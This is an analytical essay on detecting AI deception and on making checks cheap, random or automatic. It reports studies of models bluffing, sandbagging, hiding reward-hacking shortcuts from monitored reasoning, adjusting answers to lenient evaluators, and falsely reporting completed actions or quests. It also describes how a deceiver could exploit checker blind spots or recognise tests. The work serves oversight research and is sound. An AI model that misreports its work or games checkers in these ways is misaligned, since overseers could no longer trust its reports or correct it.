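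Missing information is harder to notice when a sender has a lot of evidence to choose from. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses a sender whose evidence is genuine but who can hide any part of it. The sender's best strategy is roughly to claim that things are better than they are, then show a large body of evidence that looks like what one would expect if the claim were true.

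Including some unfavourable evidence doesn't prove that an assistant selected its evidence fairly. Suppose it finds 20 studies of a drug, of which eight found the drug safe and 12 found harm. If it showed only the eight favourable studies, a reader might find the agreement suspicious. If it added two of the unfavourable ones, the reader would see ten genuine studies that each pass every check, and 80% of them would favour the drug. With 200 studies in the same proportions, the assistant could show 100 with the same 80% in favour and look even more thorough.

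An omission doesn't always signal bad news. In an example from Gieczewski and Titova, sellers gain by proving that their product is good, but any disclosure about a second, irrelevant feature hurts them. Sellers with good products therefore disclose quality and stay silent about the other feature, whatever its value.

Liang and colleagues found that training a model to satisfy users made true but misleading statements more common and more harmful. In one of their examples, GPT-4o-mini truthfully wrote that a fund had historically shown strong returns but left out its high risks. Asking models to reason step by step before answering also increased such statements, along with empty rhetoric.

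After training, the model in their simulated shop falsely claimed that a product had a feature more often when the feature was "unknown" than when the model knew the product lacked it. "Unknown" here means unknown to the model. The customer could see only the price in both cases, so the two cases differed in what the model knew, not in what the customer could check. The result therefore doesn't show whether models lie more where nobody can check. Guessing without evidence is a different fault from denying a known fact, even if it misleads the customer just as much.

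### Whether models adjust to the chance of a check

We would expect a strategic deceiver to lie more to people who are unlikely to check. The customer-service test described earlier, from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, used an AI to play a customer who started with low, medium or high trust in the agent. Customers with more trust checked less. Low-trust customers detected 72% of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most, while high-trust customers detected 32%.

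Across all 18 models, and without any instruction to lie, the agents lied in about a quarter of cases at every level of customer trust. But they weren't told how trusting the customer was and could have learned it only from the conversation, so the result doesn't show that they would ignore a clear sign that their claims wouldn't be checked.

The agents also told lies that customers could have checked by looking up the company's policies. In every domain except debt collection, between 82% and 96% of the lies involved an invented policy. These figures include lies the researchers had instructed the agents to tell, but they suggest that many current models lie less carefully than a strategic deceiver would.

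A system that can recognise a test doesn't need to judge whether each claim will be checked. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, and lies only when it thinks a conversation is real, and then half the time. It would lie 5% of the time in tests and 45% of the time with real users.

In 2026, developers reported that some models sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a task looks like a test. Developers now routinely look for this, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested, although recognising a test isn't dishonest in itself and a model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises one.

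Google also found that a penalty can make bad behaviour less visible without making it less common (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). It analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model could earn reward by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. Over the run, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

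If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. So the pressure on the written reasoning probably caused the model to mention shortcuts less. Training could have had this effect without the model planning to hide anything, and it made the reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour.

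### How a deceiver might slip

A deceiver has to predict which claims people will check, and it may predict badly. Suppose it tells 20 lies and thinks each has a 1% chance of detection. If it is right, the chance that somebody detects at least one is 18%. If two of the lies actually have a 50% chance each, the overall risk rises to 79%.

Some claims also become checkable later. A developer might examine old logs, a company might release private data, or a new tool might make it easy to search sources that nobody had time to read. A deceptive system that cares about the distant future has to plan for such checks, whereas an honest system only has to say what it believes. A deceptive system that expects its developer to replace it within months has less reason to plan for later checks.

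A single false claim has serious consequences for an AI system only if somebody can show that it was more than a mistake. Suppose honest systems are right on 95% of checked claims and strategic deceivers on 90%. One failed check then only halves the odds that a system is honest, and most readers would excuse it. Researchers have a much stronger case that a model lied if they can show that it answered correctly when asked neutrally and falsely when it had something to gain. The developer can then retrain or withdraw the model everywhere, so one well-documented lie could have far worse consequences for a model than for a single human adviser.

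The risk of slipping up is therefore a better argument against outright lies than against omissions and misleading truths. A deceiver caught leaving out a study can say it judged the study unimportant, and an honest system would sometimes say the same.

### Whether honesty carries over to unchecked questions

A model trained to be honest on checkable questions might be honest on other questions too. It has to learn some general way of answering, and saying what it believes may be simpler than working out what each checker would accept. But imitating a checker might also be simple, so we need experiments to find out which approach models learn.

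In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested what small models learn when one kind of answer is rewarded only if it passes a check and another is rewarded without a check. In one task, the model had to say whether a short computer program was correct. If it said the program had a bug, it had to give an input on which the program failed, and it earned a reward r only if a checker confirmed the failure. If it said the program was correct, it earned a smaller reward b without any check, even when the program had a bug.

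Let a be the share of the model's reported failures that the checker confirms. On a buggy program, the honest answer earns ar on average and the bluff earns b, so training should favour honesty if

ar > b.

One of the code models started with a = 0.735. If b is 1, r has to be more than about 1.36 for honesty to be the better strategy.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school mathematics problems where "I don't know" earned a reward without a check. When honesty earned more reward at the start, no run ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Most runs well below the threshold ended in bluffing. Just below it, a model could become honest again if practice with the checker improved its answers quickly enough. With ar at 95% of b on one logic task, all four runs with a real checker ended at least 68% honest. Four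 runs that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start, all ended in bluffing.

The model seems to have retained the right answers while bluffing. Before this training, the researchers had found a way to read the right answer on one of the logic tasks from the model's internal activity. The same method still worked after the model started bluffing.

Rewarding the checked answer much more highly caused a different problem. When ar was three times b, both code models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy. Starting with a high reward and lowering it later worked better. On a harder logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where the same model, trained at that level from the start, fell to between 4% and 15%.

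These results show that partial checking can teach a model to bluff or to be honest, depending on the reward for unchecked answers. The experiments didn't directly test whether honesty carries over to questions that training never rewarded. The models were also small and the answers simple, so the exact thresholds may not apply to large assistants.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn from lenient evaluators and then behave well for a stricter one. They gave a small model simple sums with a user's answer and asked whether the answer was right. Training rewarded the model for agreeing with users even when they were wrong, and a label in each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they gave the model a label it had never seen, which described a strict evaluator.

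Models trained without labels wrongly agreed with the user 47.9% of the time. With accurate labels, the average fell to 21.6%, although three of the nine training runs didn't improve. Randomly shuffled labels didn't help, so the models must have learned something from what the labels meant.

The model became more accurate under stricter checking than it had ever experienced, which is encouraging. But it agreed with wrong answers more often when the label described a more lenient evaluator. It had learned to adapt its answers to the evaluator, as a strategic deceiver also does. To get honest answers in use, a developer would have to keep telling the model that a strict evaluator was watching, and the model would have to believe it.

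Harris and colleagues also discuss earlier work in which researchers trained strong models on a weaker model's answers. The strong models corrected some of the weaker model's errors but copied others, so they had learned something closer to the intended task than simple imitation. This suggests good behaviour can spread beyond the cases a trainer gets right, though it is less clear that it would spread to cases where a wrong answer earns more reward than a right one.

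The customer-service researchers found that honesty training reduced lying in their own test. But customers in that test could look up the company's policies, so the result is weak evidence about claims that nobody can check. In another of their experiments, training that took account of how well lies worked made a model's remaining lies more successful in conversations without a business incentive. The training didn't clearly change how often the model lied when it had an incentive, so an audit that only counted lies could have missed the increase in their success.

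For a more direct test, researchers could train a model on questions with public answers, then ask it questions whose answers it has good reason to think nobody can check. They would need to secretly know the answers to the second set, and to establish separately what the model believed. They would also need to give the model something to gain from a false answer, because a model with no reason to lie could pass by repeating what it knows.

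## Making checks cheap, random or automatic

Lying loses more than it gains on average when p > V/(V + L), where p is the chance of detection, V is the gain from an undetected lie and L is the loss from a detected one. Making checks easier should raise p by getting people to check more often, but a change that doubles how often they check leaves p the same if it also halves the share of errors they notice.

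### Putting the evidence next to the claim

Showing readers the evidence, instead of only a link to it, should make them check more often. An assistant could print the drug regulator's sentence about kidneys directly under its own. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) found that people generally took longer to check a cited sentence the more it paraphrased the source instead of quoting it.

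Numbers can also be linked to their sources. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) describes a method in which a language model summarises a basketball game but writes a placeholder wherever a statistic belongs. Each placeholder refers to a cell in the table of results, and software fills in the value. Readers can hover over a number to see which cell it came from. Sixty people checked such summaries for errors, with and without these links. With the links, people took 20% less time and found errors just as often.

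Other aids save time but make people worse at finding errors. *HoT* (2025) tests a method where a model marks the key facts in a question and highlights them again where its answer uses them. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge each answer. With highlights, they were faster and accepted more of the right answers, but they also accepted more of the wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the experiment with popular-science articles described earlier, found a similar problem with AI explanations but not with retrieved passages.

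| Aid | Checking time | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers linked to table cells | 20% less | No difference found |
| Three retrieved passages | 28% less | About 81%, up from 74% |
| Highlighted facts | 24% less | 55%, down from 72% |
| AI explanation | 45% less | About 41%, down from 74% |

Links and passages save readers the work of finding the evidence, but readers still have to judge it themselves. An explanation also gives a conclusion, which many readers seem to adopt.

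Highlights save time, which can make up for some loss of accuracy. In an hour, a reader could judge about 58 plain answers or 76 highlighted ones. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the reader will catch about two errors in that hour with or without highlights. But someone who checks only one answer is more likely to miss an error if the answer is highlighted.

Better evidence may also change how much people trust an answer without changing how they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks an AI answer into claims and matches each one to evidence in research papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. They were short of time, and the system was slow and complicated.

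### What matching software can establish

A program can compare every quotation with its source, so nobody has to decide whether a check is worth the effort. This catches faults, especially in smaller models. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to support clinical advice with exact quotations, all of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the comparison but only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's did, even after allowing for formatting differences.

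A match between a quotation and its source shows only that the source contains those words. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. Other answers made recommendations that were stronger than the quoted text or covered more people. Most models did better when told that each quotation must support every point of the claim, but many claims still went beyond their quotations.

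Programs often have to accept approximate matches, because text extracted from a PDF contains errors. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that looks for earlier work refuting a paper's claim to be new, and it accepts a quotation if enough of the words match the source. A quotation that dropped the word "not" could easily pass. The system's response to a failed match is a better model for others. If the program can't find the quotation, it automatically changes the verdict to say that the earlier work does not refute the claim. Inventing a quotation then gains the AI nothing, so V is zero and even a small penalty is enough to deter it.

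Numbers are harder to match than quotations because the same number can mean many things. In the basketball study, the placeholders pointed to the right cell more than 99% of the time, while a program that searched the table afterwards for each number in the text picked the right cell less than half the time.

In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty in company filings. They asked three AI agents 540 questions, then checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to what the agent said it did. Asked how many shares in Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

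At least 95% of each agent's scored numbers matched a source or followed from correct arithmetic. Of the claims that failed any check, between 68% and 82% had passed this matching test but referred to the wrong company, quantity, period or unit. Questions about a group's combined holding were the hardest: about 91% of the numbers in those answers passed the matching test, but fewer than half referred to the right thing. A reader who searched the filing for the number would find it and probably not check what it referred to.

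### Automated citation checkers

An automated citation checker extracts each reference from a text, looks it up in databases, downloads the source if it can, finds the relevant passages and asks a language model whether they support the claim. *RefVerifier* (2026) reports a median time of 11 minutes to check a scientific manuscript. The manuscripts had a median of 39 references and about 60 claims, and fetching the sources took most of the time. At that speed, a journal could check every submission instead of relying on reviewers who look up three or four citations.

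The volume of text to check may also grow. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) argues that cheaper drafting will lead to more court filings, so verification work could increase even if each filing contains fewer errors. In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed requiring a human to verify the citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. *GauntletScore* (2026) mentions the proposal and objects that a safeguard that depends on a tired person remembering to check will not scale.

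*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared checkers on genuine, invented and altered references to machine-learning papers. The table shows five of its results.

| Checker | Bad references flagged | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
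| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Lookup program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

GPT-5.1 found more bad references when it could search databases, but it also tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. The combination in the last row did much better because the program settled the clear cases and passed only the doubtful ones to the model. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed that program alongside the test, so they treat its score as an upper limit.

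Even that checker would raise many false alarms. If 2% of references are invented, as on SSRN in the audit described earlier, only about 35% of the references it flags will be invented. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, the figure is about 10%. An honest author with 40 genuine references would have a 78% chance of at least one false flag from the best checker in the table, if its errors are independent. Automatic penalties would therefore discourage honest citation as well as invention. A journal can avoid this by having a person look at each flag, which still takes much less time than checking every reference.

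A checker's results also depend on the references and models in the test. *GhostCite* tested whether 13 models with web search could tell valid references from invalid ones. On 100 references, half of them invalid, the models averaged 38% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. The highest-scoring model flagged every invalid reference but also 88% of the valid ones.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a fabrication. Naboulsi counted a reference as real if it gave the wrong year for a real work, but as fabricated if it gave a real title with another paper's authors. Naboulsi's first program agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't tell made-up references from real ones missing from its databases. Naboulsi needed a second stage, in which a language model searched the web, to settle the unclear cases.

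A checker's errors can also be mistaken for the writer's. Zhu and colleagues' scoring program initially marked Claude Opus 5.5 as correct about what its numbers referred to in 70.8% of claims. After they fixed the program, the same answers scored 93.8%. A financial analyst's review suggested that about 20% of the remaining failures and 5% of the passes were still scored incorrectly.

Other tests check whether the source supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) took real legal citations and either replaced the case with an unrelated one or kept the case and changed only the page number. The 14 model configurations tested as checkers caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases. In court opinions, they caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages. They often missed a wrong page because it was on the same general subject.

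More sensitive checkers tended to raise more false alarms. GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, the highest share, but also rejected 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages and rejected only 4% of the valid citations. Even 37% is above the one-third threshold that applies when L is twice V. If detection leads to a penalty, a mediocre checker that runs on every claim can deter more lies than a perceptive reader who checks one claim in a hundred.

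### Checkers that share the writer's mistakes

Suppose a model gets 5% of its claims wrong and a checker catches 90% of the errors. Undetected errors then make up 0.5% of all claims. But if the checker shares the model's false belief in half of the cases, and catches none of those errors and 90% of the rest, the figure rises to 2.75%. Shared false beliefs are most likely if the checker is the same model, or if both learned from the same mistaken web page.

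Using several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. *GauntletScore* describes a system that splits each claim into parts, gives each part to more than one independent reader and stores the answers and passages behind every verdict. If three readers each miss 10% of errors, all three would miss the same error 0.1% of the time if they were fully independent, but 10% of the time if they all missed the same errors. Every model Verma tested was much worse at finding wrong pages than wrong cases, so a second model from another company may add less protection than a fully independent reader would.

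Comparing an AI checker with people is a better test than comparing it with other models, which could share its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to grade all the models in their study, including itself. Two other AI graders broadly agreed with it, and the researchers found no sign that it favoured its own answers. More reassuringly, two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts and also agreed closely with it.

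A strategic deceiver could exploit the checker's remaining blind spots. If it can run the checker, it can try several false claims and keep one that passes, so p for that claim is close to zero no matter how well the checker scores on average. Keeping the checker secret or changing it often makes this harder, as does having a person examine a few of the claims that passed.

### Choosing claims at random

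If a reader chooses which claims to check at random, a deceiver gains nothing by being accurate only where it expects a check. Random checking raises p for the claims where it was lowest. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, V is 1 and L is 2. When the deceiver expects checks only on linked claims, a lie in an unlinked claim is worth 0.97 on average. If the reader instead checks three of the ten claims at random and recognises any false one, every lie has a 30% chance of detection and is worth only 0.1 on average. With four random checks, the deceiver loses an average of 0.2 per lie.

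Random checks can also show how often a sender is wrong. If 5% of its claims are false, the chance that 59 randomly chosen claims are all true is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 checks have just over a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only 1% are false, it takes 299 checks to have the same chance. The same number of checks is enough for a system that makes ten million claims a day, which is why spot checks suit developers and auditors better than individual readers.

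This calculation assumes that checkers recognise every false claim they examine. If they recognise only 37%, a generous estimate for ordinary readers, they need 161 checks instead of 59.

Random checking also assumes that every claim can be sampled. Checkers can't sample studies that the system left out, and they can't catch a false claim if no available record could refute it, so finding no errors in a sample doesn't rule out either problem.

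The sender must not be able to tell which claims the reader will check. The safest method is to choose them with a random number generator after the sender has finished writing. A reader who picks whatever looks interesting, or always opens the first link, is not sampling at random. The sender must also be unable to tell when it is being audited.

Even perfect random sampling protects poorly against a single serious lie. If one of an answer's 200 claims is false, 59 random checks will find it only 29.5% of the time. That is below the one-third threshold that applies when L is twice V, so the sender would still gain slightly on average by lying. V may also be much larger for a lie about a dangerous dose than for other claims. Auditors can deal with this by checking every high-stakes claim and sampling the rest, as long as the sender can't disguise a high-stakes claim as a minor one.

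### A trader and a risk manager

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested random audits on language models. A trader and a risk manager, both running on GPT-4.1, negotiated over proposed trades. The trader knew its own intent and the trade's risks. In one condition it submitted only the proposal, and in the other it added a short explanation and up to four checkable claims, such as whether it was hedging or speculating and whether the risk was within the limit. The manager audited each proposal with probability q and compared some or all of the claims with the truth.

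About half of the trades were acceptable but close to a limit. The manager approved more than 96% of these borderline trades when the trader made checkable claims, and at most about 9% when it did not. Much of this difference was built into the experiment, because the manager's rules required it to reject borderline trades that came without checkable claims.

The evidence that audits deter lying is weak. In the main test, fewer than 1% of approved trades broke a limit, even when the manager never audited anything. Something other than audits must have kept the rate low in that case.

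Deterrence also explains the results of further tests poorly. With V = 2 and L = 1, lying should be worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above two thirds. The manager audited only 30% of proposals, so the chance of detection was at most 30%, yet only 0.4% of approved trades broke a limit. When each audit covered one of the four claims, a single false claim had at most a 7.5% chance of detection, but only 0.6% of approved trades broke a limit. That rate was 1.2% with two claims per audit and 1.0% with four.

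Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the threat of a random check on one claim is enough to keep an AI system honest in all of them. It seems at least as likely that GPT-4.1 rarely tried to get unsafe trades approved, or that the manager's other rules blocked those trades. None of the reported tests combined a strong incentive to lie with no audits, so we can't tell how much lying there was to deter. The MixTalk game gives better evidence that checks matter, because its sender fabricated much more when the researchers removed the checking tools.

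### Training against a checker

Checks during training supply L directly, because a failed check lowers the model's score. But they also reward the model for learning to fool the checker.

Prover-verifier training tries to improve the checker at the same time. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) lists it among the ways to help people find a model's errors. In the version that Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, the training repeats three steps on mathematics problems with known answers:

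1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a written solution is correct.
2. A larger model, playing a helpful prover, earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The same kind of model, playing a sneaky prover, earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

The verifier then trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it. In terms of the inequality, the sneaky prover finds the lies with the lowest p, and the verifier's next round of training raises p for them. Over time, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

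This method needs problems whose answers the developers already know, so it can't directly teach a verifier to recognise falsehoods they would miss. Models can still start bluffing on answers the checker can't check, as Bottman and Oblomkov's small models did.

In a debate, an opponent looks for faults in what a model says. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. When the judges were weaker language models, the figures were 76% and 48%.

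A debate can expose omissions that quotation matching alone can't catch. If one debater quotes a character's promise but leaves out the next line, where the character takes it back, the other has a reason to quote that line. But this works only if the opponent notices the omission and the judge understands why it matters. Two copies of the same model may both overlook it. The stories were also short and contained the answers, whereas a debate about ibuprofen might depend on a study that neither debater had found.

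### Proofs that a computer checks

Checks are most reliable for mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Lean, the best-known proof checker, has a small core program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof with an invalid step fails, no matter how eminent or persuasive its author is. As long as the core program works, p is close to 1 for a false step, and a failed proof gets no credit.

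In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have also gone through and understood it. A reader who relies on the certificate doesn't need to know whether the AI system was honest, or even whether it understood the problem.

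The reader does need to know that the formal theorem matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial takes a string of bits and gives a value between 0 and 1, and that value varies appreciably, then at least one bit must have an appreciable influence on it. The minimum influence may depend on the polynomial's degree and on how much its value varies, but not on the number of bits.

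Without that last condition, the theorem would be easy to prove. The n bits together account for all the variation, so at least one of them must account for roughly 1/n of it. Lean would also accept a proof of this easier theorem, because Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it is given. A deceiver who couldn't get a false step past Lean could still prove the wrong theorem and describe it in English as the right one.

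A reader therefore has to check the wording of the theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions (Lean can list the assumptions). This is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, though it still requires someone who knows the subject. Few other claims can be checked this thoroughly. In a clinical trial, for example, Lean could check the arithmetic but not whether the patients took their tablets.

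### Comparing an agent's report with its logs

When a coding agent says "I ran the tests and they all passed", the user often has no evidence except the agent's word. A log can make the claim checkable and so raise p from almost zero. If the system that runs the commands records each one with its time and output, the user can see whether the tests ran, whether they ran after the last code change, and what the results were.

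In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken. For example, it said it had run Python code on a laptop outside ChatGPT, although it had no way to run code. A user who saw an empty list of the commands it had run would have known at once that the claim was false.

A log can also confirm a misleading report. The agent may have run only the easy tests, or deleted one that kept failing. In either case, "all the tests passed" can be true of the tests that ran. To notice this, the user has to compare the log with the full set of tests and with the changes to the code. Software can make both comparisons automatically.

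The log must be complete, and the agent must not be able to alter it. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes two AI agents that recorded a source file, a job number and the accepted analysis for every figure they reported. Spot checks of four figures all matched the files, but if 5% of the figures were wrong, four random checks would still all pass 81% of the time. The notebook's database also held no digital fingerprint for 62% of its files, so it couldn't show whether anyone had changed those files later.

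Bronder (2026) shows in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* that false reports can depend on which answers an agent is allowed to give. The language model GLM-5.2 played a text adventure in which the software detected when the model completed its quest and automatically ended the game, so any declaration by the model that the quest was complete had to be false. When the model could stop only by declaring the quest complete or impossible, it falsely declared it complete in 22 of 40 games. After Bronder added the option "incomplete", the model made the false declaration in 7 of 40 games and chose "incomplete" in 28.

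The new option made an honest report possible. In terms of the deterrence threshold, it gave the model something to gain by admitting that it hadn't finished. Explaining what counted as success had a clearer effect, reducing false final reports on matched versions of the game from 18 of 59 to none of 58. Many of the earlier false reports may therefore have been misunderstandings, but comparing the reports with the logs would not have distinguished them from lies. These results come from one model in one invented world, and other agents may respond differently.

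Logs can be wrong as well. In one game, the model wrote "But I do not halt yet", but the software recorded that the model had stopped and declared its quest complete. Anyone who judged the model by the log alone would have accused it of a false report it never made.

When a claim passes a check, that is evidence for the claim, but it is evidence of the speaker's honesty only if a dishonest speaker would have been less likely to pass. Suppose a program deletes every quotation that doesn't match its source before the reader sees the answer. The remaining quotations will all match whether or not the assistant is honest, so readers can rely on them but learn nothing from them about the assistant. Someone who wants to judge the assistant should look at the deleted quotations.
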